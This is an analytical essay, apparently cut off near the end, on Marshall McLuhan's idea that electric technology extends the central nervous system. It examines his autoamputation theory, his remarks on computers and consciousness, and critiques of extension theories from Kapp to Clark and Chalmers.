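# Marshall McLuhan's idea of electric technology as an extension of the central nervous system

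## What did McLuhan mean by saying that electric media extend the nervous system?

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian professor of English and one of the founders of media theory, the study of how means of communication shape the people who use them. Monoskop's *Marshall McLuhan*, an online bibliography, lists his Cambridge doctoral thesis on the Elizabethan pamphleteer Thomas Nashe. His best-known book, *Understanding Media: The Extensions of Man*, came out in 1964. Its first seven chapters set out a general theory, and twenty-six more apply it to particular technologies, including the spoken word, roads, clothing, money, clocks, the telephone, television and automation.

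The theory rests on the idea that tools extend the human body. McLuhan (1964) wrote in his opening paragraph that people had "extended our bodies in space" during the mechanical ages and, after more than a century of electric technology, had extended "our central nervous system itself in a global embrace". The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. McLuhan counted everything from the telegraph to the computer as electric technology. He expected one further phase, the technological simulation of consciousness.

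### Medium, extension, outering

In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan defines a medium as "any extension of ourselves", which includes every technology from the wheel to the electric light. A medium's "message" is the change of scale, pace or pattern that it brings into human affairs. A railway, for example, creates new kinds of cities and work whatever freight it carries. McLuhan thought that people who focus on the freight, the "content", miss how the railway has changed them.

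An extension is a technology that takes over or amplifies a function of the body, the senses or the mind. Later in the book McLuhan added to this definition that the nervous system protects itself by numbing the extended area. Numbness is therefore part of what he meant by the word, not something he found by comparing people who have a tool with people who lack one.

McLuhan used the word "outering", a pun on "uttering", to mean putting an inner faculty outside the body in technical form. Speech is the original case, which he described as an "uttering (outering) of all our senses at once".

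### Separate organs and a single system

Most of the technologies McLuhan describes in the book extend one part of the body. The pen extends the hand, the hammer the arm, and the wheel the feet. Clothing extends the skin, since it holds in heat and marks out the wearer socially, and housing does the same for a family or a group. In a short essay, *The Agenbite of Outwit*, McLuhan also counted the city wall as a collective skin. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp had already published a theory of tools as projected organs in 1877. McLuhan's own contribution was to contrast these extensions with electric media, which he said extend the central nervous system.

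McLuhan argued that mechanisation first detaches a single function from the body and then breaks the task into uniform, repeatable steps, as on an assembly line. Electric technology, he thought, tends to do the opposite. The central nervous system coordinates the organs, and in the chapter on the telegraph he called it a unified field "quite without segments". A technology that extends it therefore extends that coordination rather than adding another limb.

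In McLuhan's argument, a telegraph line differs from a railway mainly in speed. When news and orders travel slowly, people can act for a long time before the consequences come back to them. With electric signals, action and reaction nearly coincide, as they do in a body. McLuhan's example is the Crimean War. In the winter of 1854–55, readers of *The Times* learned from William Howard Russell's reports, which McLuhan described as sent by wire, that British soldiers were dying of hunger and neglect. Such conditions were normal in the army, but now the public at home felt the injury almost as it happened and reacted with fury. McLuhan linked Florence Nightingale's hospital reforms to the same change.

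By the 1960s, electric lines had also joined into a worldwide network which, in the words of the final chapter, "has much of the character of our central nervous system". Messages carried on this network could interact. McLuhan drew on the biologist J. Z. Young, who had suggested that much of the brain's power comes from the room it provides for the effects of different stimuli to interact, so that an animal can respond to the world as a whole. McLuhan concluded that the nervous system is "a single unified field of experience" and that electric media had begun to make society into something similar. He saw a small version of this in the front page of a telegraph-age newspaper, where items that share only a date appear side by side and affect how each is read. *The Agenbite of Outwit* makes the same contrast in terms of the senses. Within a person, sight, sound and touch constantly translate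 into one another. Electric tools could do this too, unlike older tools, which McLuhan called closed systems.

These are reasons to think that electric media resemble the nervous system, and McLuhan sometimes worded his claim as a comparison. But in the book's opening paragraph he wrote that the nervous system itself has been extended, without using "like" or "as if".

McLuhan was also inconsistent about when the nervous system was first extended. In the telegraph chapter he wrote that "with the telegraph, man had initiated that outering", and he emphasized the year 1844, when Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore and Søren Kierkegaard published *The Concept of Dread*. Two chapters later he called speech "the first great extension of our central nervous system" and electric technology the second. He evidently noticed the problem, because in the telegraph chapter he exempted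 speech, in a parenthesis, from the rule that earlier technologies had each extended some part of the body.

The exemption for speech creates a problem for McLuhan's scheme. Speech carries about as far as a shout and has no worldwide network, so if it extends the nervous system, reach cannot be the test. The best remaining candidate is integration, because speech engages all the senses together. Yet in the chapter on speech McLuhan, following the philosopher Henri Bergson, wrote that language divides the human faculties and separates people from a wider shared awareness, which is close to his complaint about machines. Individual electric devices fit no better. In the same book, the telephone extends the ear and the voice, and television extends the sense of touch. The scheme might still work if each device extends a sense and the whole electric network extends the nervous system, but in a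 later interview with Playboy McLuhan said that television by itself extends the central nervous system of every viewer.

### The mechanism in "The Gadget Lover"

The fourth chapter, "The Gadget Lover", offers a medical theory of why people put parts of themselves outside their bodies and then fail to notice that they have done so. The central nervous system defends itself against excessive stimulation by isolating or cutting off the organ, sense or function under strain, which McLuhan called "autoamputation". A tool then performs the severed function with far greater force, and the nervous system can bear the increase only by going numb to it. McLuhan had already argued the first step in "Prospect", a 1962 essay excerpted by the research blog McLuhan's New Sciences (2020), where he wrote that people put no part of themselves outside until they are "under some dire pressure and fear".

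McLuhan's example is the wheel. Writing and money speed up trade, so people have more to carry, which strains their feet. The wheel relieves the strain by taking over the work of the feet, and McLuhan described it as "the feet in rotation". He called it a counter-irritant, a medical term for something that eases one irritation by producing another, as a mustard plaster does on an aching back. But a cart can move more than a porter, so traffic grows and exposes people to more of the stimulation they were escaping. They endure it by no longer perceiving any connection between the wheel and their own feet.

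The history here is shaky, because wheeled vehicles are roughly as old as the earliest writing and far older than coins. The example also doesn't show how sore feet among many people lead a particular person to invent something. McLuhan's only explanation is that group pressures and irritations accumulate until they prompt invention.

McLuhan illustrated the numbness more concretely with the audiac, a device for dentists' patients, who put on headphones and turned up a noise until they no longer felt the drill. Overloading one sense had deadened another. He thought that technologies do this to whole societies, and that whatever amplifies one sense forces the others into a new balance, which he called "closure". In his account, sensation is "always 100 per cent", and a new medium changes each sense's share.

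McLuhan's final step was to describe the user of a technology as its servomechanism, a device that adjusts itself by feedback, as an autopilot does. The paddler becomes the servomechanism of the canoe, the cowboy of the horse, and the executive of the clock, because using a thing at all means adjusting to how it works. He found the idea in the 115th Psalm, where those who make idols come to resemble them. He then went further and wrote that man becomes, "as it were, the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are for plants. A bee visits flowers for its own purposes and pollinates them in doing so. People likewise use machines for their own purposes, but they keep finding ways to modify them and so bring about new generations of machines, gaining wealth in return. The comparison adds to the servomechanism idea that users help technology reproduce as well as respond to it.

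The chapter's subtitle, "Narcissus as Narcosis", refers to the Greek myth. McLuhan derived the name Narcissus from the Greek word for numbness, though modern etymologists doubt this derivation. In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person, rather than falling in love with himself as the usual moral has it, and would have felt very differently had he known the image was his own. The image numbed him so thoroughly that the nymph Echo could not reach him even with fragments of his own speech. McLuhan argued that people are similarly fascinated by their technologies and do not recognise them as parts of themselves in another material. His contemporary example was the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff, who had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends only on how they are used, a view McLuhan called "the voice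 of the current somnambulism".

The reading fits only half of the story. In Ovid's version, which is the best known, Narcissus eventually realises that the face in the water is his own, but he still wastes away. This is awkward for McLuhan, who hoped that understanding the effects of media would give people some freedom from them.

Electric technology follows the same steps, but the organ is the central nervous system. McLuhan regarded the body as a set of buffers that absorb shocks before they reach this system. Since the invention of printing, he suggested, machines had taken over one bodily function after another, until social life became too violent and overstimulating for the nervous system to endure. This was the stress that led people to put outside themselves "a live model of the central nervous system itself". McLuhan called this "a desperate and suicidal autoamputation" because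 a defence that exists to save the nervous system had cut it off. Electricity amplifies awareness, so that everyone receives everyone else's troubles at once, with nothing in between. In *The Agenbite of Outwit* he pictured "a man wearing his skull inside and his brain outside". A passage of "Prospect", reproduced in McLuhan's New Sciences' *McLuhan’s health 1957-1967* (2026), compares the condition to living without a skin. He held to the idea for years; McLuhan (1976) still described the hidden ground of electric media as "the human nervous system minus the human body".

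The numbness has to be just as general. People must numb the extended nervous system, McLuhan wrote, "or we will die". In his theory every extension deadens people, so electric media must too, but he also held that they had heightened the sense of responsibility and forced people into one another's lives. He described the electric age as one of both apathy and "consciousness of the unconscious", because the work of awareness passes from the numbed nervous system to "the physical life of man". He did not explain how this happens. Without an explanation, an indifferent public and an aroused one both count as confirmation of the theory.

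### Does the physiology support him?

McLuhan took his medical ideas from Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas. He conceded that neither had meant to explain invention, but claimed that their theory of disease "goes far to explain" why people extend their bodies.

McLuhan had a connection to Selye, an endocrinologist in Montreal, through *Explorations*, the journal he ran with the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter. The Explorations Project's *Footnotes* include an article on stress that Selye published in the journal's first issue, in 1953. Selye's theory grew out of experiments on rats in the 1930s. He injected some with impure tissue extracts and exposed others to cold, injury or exhausting exercise, and each time he found much the same changes: enlarged adrenal glands, a shrunken thymus and stomach ulcers. He concluded that the body has one general response to any severe demand, carried largely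 by hormones. If the demand continues, the response passes from alarm through resistance to exhaustion.

McLuhan liked the form of this explanation. In *Stress*, an item in the eighth issue of *Explorations*, he praised Selye for rejecting the idea that each disease has a specific cause which doctors must isolate. *Understanding Media* draws the full parallel, arguing that students of media should look at the medium and its surroundings as well as the content, just as Selye looked at the organism's total situation. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't support autoamputation. Selye's response is the same whatever the injury, while McLuhan needs one that removes a specific part of the body, such as the foot or the eye. Selye did describe inflammation as a barricade around an irritant, but that barricade contains the source of the harm and doesn't pass the organ's work to a tool.

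The idea of autoamputation comes from Jonas, whose *Irritation and Counterirritation* appeared in 1962. McLuhan's New Sciences' *Jonas on 'Jimmy'* (2026) sets his text beside McLuhan's. Jimmy was an irritable, preoccupied patient who took five to ten aspirins a day for headaches, though repeated check-ups found nothing. Jonas hypothesized that a brain which cannot tolerate excessive stimulation starts an "amputative process". In his account, the senses grow duller, the muscles around the skull tighten, and the resulting headache is the brain's attempt to eliminate itself, "a form of biological suicide". McLuhan's New Sciences points out that McLuhan's account of shock also follows Jonas closely. Jonas had imagined someone who steps through a faulty lift door, drops six feet and lands unhurt. The person feels nothing at first and only afterwards begins to sweat and tremble.

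Jonas supplies the strain, the defensive cutting-off and the numbness, but not the step on which the theory of technology depends. In his cases, such as Jimmy's headaches, the brain reduces what comes in, but no tool results. McLuhan added the claim that the severed function reappears in the world in amplified form, and his evidence for this is the history of inventions that he wanted it to explain. The time-scale does not fit either. The person in the lift shaft gradually recovers feeling, whereas the blindness to the alphabet's effects that McLuhan described had lasted more than two thousand years, in generations that never felt the original shock.

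Jonas's book may have impressed McLuhan for a personal reason. He had blackouts and severe headaches from the late 1950s, a near-fatal stroke in 1960, and a large brain tumour removed in 1967. "McLuhan's New Sciences" treats his descriptions of electric technology as "less sociology than autobiographical reports". This is plausible conjecture, and it has no bearing on whether his theory is true.

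The best-known attack on the physiology came from Jonathan Miller, an English stage director who had trained as a doctor, in *McLuhan* (1971). Miller thought some of the claims were too confused to be false. He argued that a light can have intensity because intensity belongs to the stimulus, but vision itself has no intensity for print to increase. He also thought McLuhan had reversed cause and effect, since people's interests determine how they use their eyes and ears, and heavy use of one sense does not bias the mind. If Miller is right, his objections undermine the middle step of McLuhan's mechanism, in which a medium raises one sense at the expense of the rest. Miller concluded, in a passage the bookseller Menrva Books reproduces, that he could not remember "a single theory which even begins to hold water", although he also recalled his intense excitement on first reading McLuhan in 1960.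 A reviewer in Studio International (1971) saw the attack as partly a tribute, since McLuhan had at least awakened perception and started a debate.

McLuhan replied in a letter to *The Listener* that October. McLuhan (1971) complained that Miller "prefers argument to enlightenment", and answered his demand for "ocular proof" of media effects with a line from James Joyce to the effect that invisible things are invincible. This reply answers neither objection. It also uses the numbness thesis to deflect criticism, because anyone who fails to see the effects counts as another example of them.

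A better defence is that the physiology is a metaphor. The text partly supports this reading, since the autoamputation passage is full of phrases such as "as if", "it could well be" and "to the degree that this is so". On this reading, McLuhan was pointing out that people come to rely on their tools, stop noticing them and adapt their behaviour to them, which anyone can check by watching drivers or office workers. The sentence about numbing ourselves or dying is harder to take figuratively, and so is his claim to have explained why people invent. The metaphorical reading has to give up that explanation, because it depends on real stress to the nerves. It also removes his reason for treating electric technology as a special danger, which was that the amputation was suicidal because it left a real nervous system without protection.

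## What did McLuhan say about computers and consciousness?

McLuhan's remarks on computers are scattered through *Understanding Media*, and he rarely explained how they fit together. The first comes in the Introduction, straight after the sentence about extending the nervous system. McLuhan described the "final phase" of extension as the technological simulation of consciousness, when "the creative process of knowing" would extend "collectively and corporately" (as one body) to the whole of society. He wrote that whether this would be "a good thing" was a question that "admits of a wide solution", meaning that it has many possible answers.

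The sentence combines two ideas. Simulating consciousness means building a machine that does something like what a mind does, while extending knowing to a whole society means having people know things jointly. One computer in a locked room might achieve the first without the second. McLuhan treated them as a single event, which causes problems in the later chapters.

### Turning people into information

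In the fifth chapter McLuhan recalled Lewis Carroll's joke about maps so large that farmers object to having their fields covered. He thought data gathering had reached a similar point, with a computer recording each stick of chewing gum a person reaches for and turning the gesture into "a new probability curve". This was an exaggeration in 1964. He explained it by saying that private lives had become "information processes" because people had put their nervous systems outside themselves. That may explain why the data exist, but it leaves out the companies that wanted to collect them.

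His later comments were gloomier. Kuhns (2024), in *McLuhan on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a collection of sourced quotations, quotes him as saying in 1970 that the more data banks record about people, "the less we exist". In a 1969 advertisement for his newsletter, McLuhan predicted that the great privilege of future elites would be to erase what computers held about them.

In Chapter 6, McLuhan treated every medium as a kind of translator. Speech turns sensations into sounds that can call up an absent thing at any moment, so he counted words as an early form of "information retrieval". He thought electric media translate people themselves, and he expected all the older extensions of the body, including cities, to turn into information systems. The poet Stéphane Mallarmé thought the world exists to end in a book, and McLuhan believed it was now possible to "transfer the entire show to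 the memory of a computer".

McLuhan also proposed transferring human consciousness to computers. He started from the old philosophical idea of a "common sense", a faculty that combines information from the separate senses into one image. He argued that people had long taken this unified ratio among the senses as the mark of reason, and that they could now program ratios that "approach the condition of consciousness", though he named no machine that did so. Moving consciousness into "the computer world" would then be only "a further stage". The attraction for him was that people could program consciousness so that it "cannot be numbed nor distracted" by entertainment.

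However, McLuhan also held that extending a faculty numbs it, so extending consciousness should numb consciousness. Someone would also have to write the program, and that person would be as numb as everyone else.

On the same page McLuhan quoted a sample from Mark II, a translating machine, that he had found in a book by the historian Daniel Boorstin. The machine had rendered a Russian critic's remark on Tolstoy with the phrases "War and World (peace" and "not stands) costs on place". The Russian word *mir* means both "world" and "peace", and the words for "stands" and "costs" are spelled alike, so the machine printed both meanings for the reader to choose between. McLuhan introduced the sample with mock grandeur and drew no lesson from it. But Mark II could not fit each word to the sense of the whole, and that ability is close to what he thought consciousness is.

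In chapter 7, McLuhan thought it ridiculous for broadcasters to say that they gave the public what it wanted when their programmes were playing over the public's own nerves. He wrote that people had let companies take "a lease on our eyes and ears and nerves", and that after this "we don't really have any rights left". He compared it to giving a private corporation the common speech or the earth's atmosphere. Archimedes had said he could move the world if he had a place to stand. According to McLuhan, Archimedes would today stand on people's eyes, ears, nerves and brains, which people had already leased to companies.

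His targets were commercial media such as radio and television, not computer makers. The warning is also hard to reconcile with his attack on Sarnoff. If a medium's effects don't depend on how anyone uses it, a public broadcaster should do as much harm as a private one. McLuhan partly answered this in chapter 5, where he wrote that owners care less about programmes than about the medium itself, because they know the power comes from the medium. On that view, the lease gives them control over the "tempo or pattern" of people's surroundings, whatever is on. But the claim about rights depends on the network being part of a person's body in a fairly literal sense. Otherwise, it is a reasonable but familiar objection to concentrated ownership.

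### From translation to silence

Chapter 8, on the spoken word, contains the most hopeful passage about computers. McLuhan wrote that they promised instant translation between any two languages, and so "a Pentecostal condition of universal understanding and unity". At Pentecost in the New Testament, the apostles speak and each foreigner in the crowd hears his own language, which Christians have often read as the undoing of the Tower of Babel. McLuhan suggested that the next logical step was to bypass language altogether in favour of "a general cosmic consciousness".

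This step doesn't seem logical, because perfect translation would remove much of the reason for giving up languages. McLuhan argued for it by saying that electric technology "does not need words any more than the digital computer needs numbers". He had a point about computers, which work by switching between physical states that people interpret as numbers. But those states carry information only if they follow a consistent code. People who shared their thoughts without words would also need some code, and McLuhan didn't say what it would be.

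It is also unclear whether the result would be peaceful. He wrote that speechlessness "could confer a perpetuity of collective harmony and peace", comparing it to weightlessness, which he said biologists expected to bring physical immortality. But three chapters earlier he had called the coming interdependence a "terrible" fate for Western people used to living as separate individuals.

### Storage, speed and feedback

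McLuhan gave his fullest account of how computers work in the final chapter, on automation. He reduced the computer to two functions, storing information and speeding it up, and called these "the basic features of any medium of communication whatever". Writing, for example, stores speech, and a road speeds up the messenger. He thought electricity differed because it stored and moved "perception and information" rather than physical things, and because it was approaching the speed of light, beyond which nothing could accelerate further.

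He also noticed that electric machines separate power from the task. The force of a hammer goes into hammering, but the same current can drive any number of operations, just as a telegraph works equally well in French or German. His best example is a machine for making car exhaust pipes, which could make eighty different kinds in succession as cheaply as eighty of the same kind. McLuhan regarded this as a return to the flexibility of the human hand, and concluded that people who feared that automation would make the world uniform were thinking of older machines.

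The other important feature was feedback, which McLuhan defined as an information loop added where there had been only a one-way flow, so that a machine can respond to its surroundings. Such loops join machines into a plant and plants into an industry, until the whole economy has to adjust together, like an organism. He thought feedback ended the habit of arranging things in a line, a habit he traced to the alphabet.

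This account describes factories well and computers less well. Feedback is not unique to electric technology, since James Watt's steam engines had governors in the 1780s, with spinning weights that closed the valve when the engine ran too fast. The digital computers of 1964 also carried out their instructions largely one after another. *The Global Village*, written with Bruce Powers and published in 1989, after McLuhan's death, comes closer to describing computers. In a passage that Kuhns includes, it describes the computer as speeding up "logical sequential calculations" until, at the limit, they turn into the recognition of whole patterns.

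McLuhan's two basic features of the computer, storage and speed, would also describe a library with a very fast clerk. They leave out why a computer can do so many different jobs, which is that it follows stored instructions and can select the next one according to the result of the last. McLuhan did recognize this versatility in the exhaust-pipe machine.

### The argument from interrelation

The automation chapter also contains the nearest thing in the book to an argument about machine consciousness. The wording in Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, is that any process approaching "instant interrelation of a total field" tends to rise to "the level of conscious awareness", so that computers "seem to 'think'". McLuhan added that computers were in fact highly specialised and lacked the full interrelation that makes for consciousness, though they could "be made to simulate"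 the process. Together with what he wrote about the brain a few pages earlier, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The nervous system is conscious because it brings a whole field of experience together.
2. Electricity allows the parts of a system to affect one another almost instantly.
3. Any system in which this happens across a whole field tends towards conscious awareness.
4. Electric networks and computers therefore approach consciousness as they become less specialised.

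The idea that consciousness depends on integration is respectable. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has since built a theory around it, although he and his colleagues hold that a conventional digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. The problem with McLuhan's argument is in the third step. In his description, the brain brings together "impressions and experiences", so the experience is already there, whereas an electric network brings together signals. Nobody supposes that a power grid feels anything, for example, although its generators keep in step across a continent and respond to one another within seconds.

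Speed is a poor criterion for consciousness. Telegraph signals travel far faster than nerve impulses, which reach about a hundred metres a second at most, yet telegraph systems are not conscious. A defender could reply that McLuhan described only a tendency, and that he meant "total field" to exclude things like power grids. But he never explained how to tell a total field from a large network, except that the field is conscious, which makes the argument circular.

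He then wrote, in his best-known sentence on the subject, that a conscious computer would still be an extension of human consciousness, "as a telescope is an extension of our eyes", or as a dummy is of the ventriloquist. In chapter 6 he had written that consciousness in a computer would "necessarily" be an extension, as the wheel is of the feet. He gave no reason in either place. If every technology is an extension, the claim is true by definition, but then we learn nothing from it about what a conscious machine would be like.

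The comparisons with a telescope and a ventriloquist's dummy also don't fit a conscious computer. The person using a telescope or dummy does the seeing or speaking, so a computer like either of them wouldn't be conscious. A conscious computer would have its own experiences, which would make a child a closer comparison than a dummy. Parents make a child and teach it to speak, but they don't have its experiences and can't count on it to say what they would say. McLuhan's own theory also casts doubt on the ventriloquist's control, since he held that people become the servomechanisms of the things they use.

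### What changed after 1964

McLuhan continued to expect an extension of consciousness, but in his later remarks he more often described the computer as a link between human minds than as something that might have a mind. After a lecture at a New York church in 1965, he spoke of "a kind of computerized ESP" (extrasensory perception) and said that a computer the size of a hearing aid might eventually pass private experience through everyone's shared experience, "the way dreams do now". The following year he said that the computer's real job was discovery and had nothing to do with retrieval, because recalling memories at very high speed reveals patterns that ordinary perception misses. In 1967 he complained that people were giving computers only the old jobs, which he compared to fitting the first cars with holders for buggy whips.

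A quotation often cited as McLuhan's prediction of the internet seems to join two remarks from this later period. It begins "The next medium, whatever it is", suggests that this medium may be the extension of consciousness, and then describes a computer that makes libraries obsolete and delivers tailored data. Toronto Life's *In the ’60s, Marshall McLuhan was Toronto’s most famous intellectual* dates the computer sentence to 1962, as does Mental Floss' *Marshall McLuhan, the Man Who Predicted the Internet in 1962*. The opening comes from a talk of October 1965. One page of the Estate's dictionary prints both sentences under that talk, but in the version published in the journal *Perspecta* in 1967, which Kuhns also quotes, the first sentence continues differently and does not mention a computer. Another entry places the computer sentence in *The Global Village*. The sentence's vocabulary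 fits that later date, because the verbs "enhance", "obsolesce", "retrieve" and "flip" match the four questions McLuhan was asking of every technology in the 1970s.

The 1969 Playboy interview is McLuhan's longest later statement on the subject. Asked whether he was talking about global telepathy, he answered "Precisely" and imagined "a world consciousness" linked to "a world computer". Much of this repeats chapter 8, but the "cosmic consciousness" of 1964 has become a "cosmic unconsciousness", and he didn't explain which he meant. The difference matters because a shared unconscious would not give people the awareness of media that he thought they needed.

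He also proposed using computers to program "the sensory life of whole populations". A computer might cut television in Italy by five hours to encourage newspaper reading during an election, or add twenty-five hours in Venezuela to calm a public that radio had stirred up. When the interviewer asked how this differed from brainwashing, McLuhan conceded that it could be brainwashing "or far worse", but called such alarm useless. He said that the content of the programming was "in our own hands", and shortly afterwards that he couldn't stop these trends even if he thought them disastrous. Five years earlier he had warned about companies leasing people's nerves, but he didn't say who would exercise this far more complete form of control.

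By 1972 he had also stopped treating the extension of consciousness as a question with many answers. In *Take Today*, he and Barrington Nevitt wrote that survival "would seem to depend" on extending consciousness "as an environment", and that this had "already begun with the computer". He had argued in a 1968 book with the designer Harley Parker that only a technological extension of private and collective consciousness could counter the effects of electric technology, and that individual awareness and opposition were futile. This is hard to reconcile with his 1969 *Playboy* interview, in which he said that understanding media gives people some control over them.

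### Bergson, Teilhard and the mystical body

McLuhan was a convert to Catholicism, and his hope for a single human consciousness was partly religious. Its philosophical side came from Bergson, whose *Creative Evolution* (1907) McLuhan read as an account of a fall into language. He thought electricity might restore the shared awareness that preceded this fall, which he called "the collective unconscious dreamt of by Bergson", though the term is Carl Jung's. McLuhan also exaggerated Bergson's pessimism about language. Bergson thought that words freed the intellect from being tied to its objects, and he regarded this as a liberation as well as a loss. His way back to a fuller grasp of life was intuition, which takes mental effort that no network could make on a person's behalf.

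Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave technology a much larger role. He believed that evolution moves towards greater complexity and therefore greater consciousness. Human thought, in his view, was forming a layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere, and would finally converge on Christ. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), McLuhan quoted Teilhard's claim that the discovery of electromagnetic waves was a "prodigious biological event" that made each person present everywhere on earth. McLuhan distanced himself somewhat, calling Teilhard "a very Romantic biologist" and his testimony "lyrical". On the same page, McLuhan warned that the world had become "an electronic brain" and that, unless people understood what was happening, they would enter "a phase of panic terrors".

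Elsewhere McLuhan was more generous to Teilhard. In 1961 he credited him with having "correctly defined the major change of our age", whatever the weaknesses of his work. The next year he equated the noosphere with a globe that had become "a single computer". In a letter of August 1963, which Kuhns quotes, he called the idea that electromagnetism extends the central nervous system "a persistent theme" of Teilhard's book, and one familiar to biologists. So McLuhan traced the central claim of *Understanding Media* to a work of religious speculation, which the biologist Peter Medawar had harshly criticized in a 1961 review. The weakest step in the argument from interrelation also looks much like Teilhard's rule that consciousness rises with complexity. McLuhan may have thought it too obvious to defend because he had read it in Teilhard as a law of nature.

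In *Playboy* he made the theology explicit, saying that a worldwide consciousness would be "a new interpretation of the mystical body of Christ", the doctrine that believers form one body with Christ at its head. The comparison is loose, because in St Paul's version the members of the body keep their different functions, and the Holy Spirit, not faster communication, unites them. When the interviewer suggested that this was more mystical than technological, McLuhan agreed and said that mysticism is "tomorrow's science dreamed today".

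He did not think the happy outcome was assured. At the end of the interview he said the extension of consciousness could bring in the millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ, but could also produce the Anti-Christ, which he described as the "rough beast" of W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming". McLuhan's New Sciences' *Yeats' rough beast slouching toward Bethlehem* (2024) interprets the image as holding both possibilities. McLuhan thought the outcome would depend on how people perceived the change and reacted to it. In a 1977 interview he rejected the words "optimist" and "pessimist" and called himself "an apocalyptic".

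## Can a technology really be an extension of the nervous system?

The answer depends on what "extension" means, and McLuhan used the word in at least three ways. He implied that a device copies an organ when he called electric media "a live model" of the central nervous system. He meant that a device amplifies something the body already does when he wrote that extensions exist "to increase power and speed". He treated the device as part of the person when he pictured an organism that wears "its nerves outside its hide". A telegraph line could be an extension in any one of these senses without being one in the others.

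### Copying an organ

The idea that tools copy organs comes from Ernst Kapp, who argued in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877, reprinted in part in 2013) that people unconsciously transfer the form and workings of their bodies to the things they make. A bent finger becomes a hook, and the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl. *Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp, finds traces of him in McLuhan's work. Any influence was probably indirect, since *Understanding Media* never refers to Kapp, as the philosopher Philip Brey notes in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (2000).

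The telegraph was Kapp's best case. He thought its resemblance to the nervous system "self-evident" and, according to Urbanomic's *TH12. Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit*, listed anatomists who had already noticed it. According to Brey, Kapp believed one could say, without qualifiers such as "so to speak", that the cables were the nerves of humanity and that nerves were the cables of the animal body. This is very close to the central claim McLuhan made eighty-seven years later.

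But Kapp stopped short of McLuhan's conclusion. In his chapter on the state, he wrote that he had not been entitled to speak of a telegraph "organism". He thought language came closer, because it reflects the relations among all the body's functions, but he reserved the term "total projection" for the state. In his view, the telegraph copied the nerves but not the unity they give an animal, whereas McLuhan thought the wires had that unity too.

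The likeness is also weaker than Kapp believed. Current flows along a wire, whereas a nerve fibre has to keep renewing its signal by letting charged atoms through its membrane, so it works more like a chain of relay stations and is much slower. It is also doubtful that anyone copied the nerves. Samuel Morse traced his telegraph to a conversation about electromagnets on board a ship, and some ideas passed from telegraphy to the study of nerves instead. *Helmholtz' apparatuses. Telegraphy as working model of nerve physiology* concerns the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who used the telegraph as a model in his research on nerves. Scientists who already think of nerves as wires will naturally see a likeness between the two. Kapp could reply that the copying is unconscious, so inventors' own accounts don't count, but then no historical evidence could count against his claim.

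Brey objects that books, fishing nets, telephones and aeroplanes don't look like any organ. Comparing a net to webbed fingers doesn't show much, since any two things are alike in some respect.

### Amplifying a function

As Brey points out, McLuhan claimed only that devices share functions with organs, not that they resemble them in form. On this reading, the claim about the nervous system is modest and largely true, since electric media carry, store and retrieve information, as brains and nerves do. But the nervous system also controls breathing, balance and movement, which the telegraph does not.

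Brey argues that even this version fails as a theory of all technology, because many devices, such as explosives, electromagnets, roads and electric lighting, do things that no organ does. Electric lighting is an awkward case for McLuhan because it was one of his leading examples of a medium. He could answer that a lamp extends the eye by letting it work at night, but the lamp only supplies light that the eye needs and does none of the seeing. Brey also anticipates a defence that relies on vaguer descriptions, in which an ionizer resembles the hand because both "transform matter", but this would leave the theory with almost no content.

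Brey distinguishes three ways a device can relate to an organ whose function it shares. A car replaces the legs, clothing supplements the skin, and a telescope works with the eye to see further than the eye could alone. In McLuhan's theory of autoamputation, every extension is a replacement. But the telegraph didn't replace anyone's nerves, since an operator needed working ears, fingers and brain to use it, just as an astronomer needs working eyes to use a telescope. If electric media extend the nervous system in the way a telescope extends the eye, it makes no sense to call the extension a "suicidal" amputation.

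Later critics credit McLuhan with paying attention to what people lose when they rely on a tool, but complain that he never settled what an extension is. Clothes, telephones and electric networks all count as extensions, apparently in different senses. The difficulty is greatest for mental faculties, because it is unclear whether a device has to reproduce the process, the result or the underlying brain activity. A calculator gives the same product as a person doing long multiplication but reaches it differently. McLuhan leaves the same question open for his "simulation of consciousness", where it matters much more.

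Brey himself proposes that artifacts extend the means by which people carry out their intentions. For example, someone who wants an apple ten feet up an unclimbable tree can't reach it with their arms and legs alone, but can get it with a stick, a ladder or a chainsaw. On this view, an artifact doesn't have to resemble an organ or do an organ's job, so the lamp and the electromagnet are no longer a problem for the theory.

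Brey's account is more defensible than McLuhan's, but it may be too broad. Brey accepts that a hired expert who does a landlord's calculations is an extension of the landlord's mind, and that a trained ox can be an extension too. Critics have pointed out that anything outside the body that helps someone achieve a goal counts as an extension by definition, which explains why Brey finds no counterexamples. McLuhan would have had another reason to reject the account, because his contrast between mechanical and electric technology disappears if a telegraph and a shovel both simply add to what people can do.

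### Becoming part of the person

A more literal kind of extension has had serious defenders since the 1990s. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that a process outside the head is thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their imagination.

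Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. On their view, a twin with an identical brain who had written down 51st Street would have a different belief.

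They did not think that every useful object qualifies. Four things make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically once he finds it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

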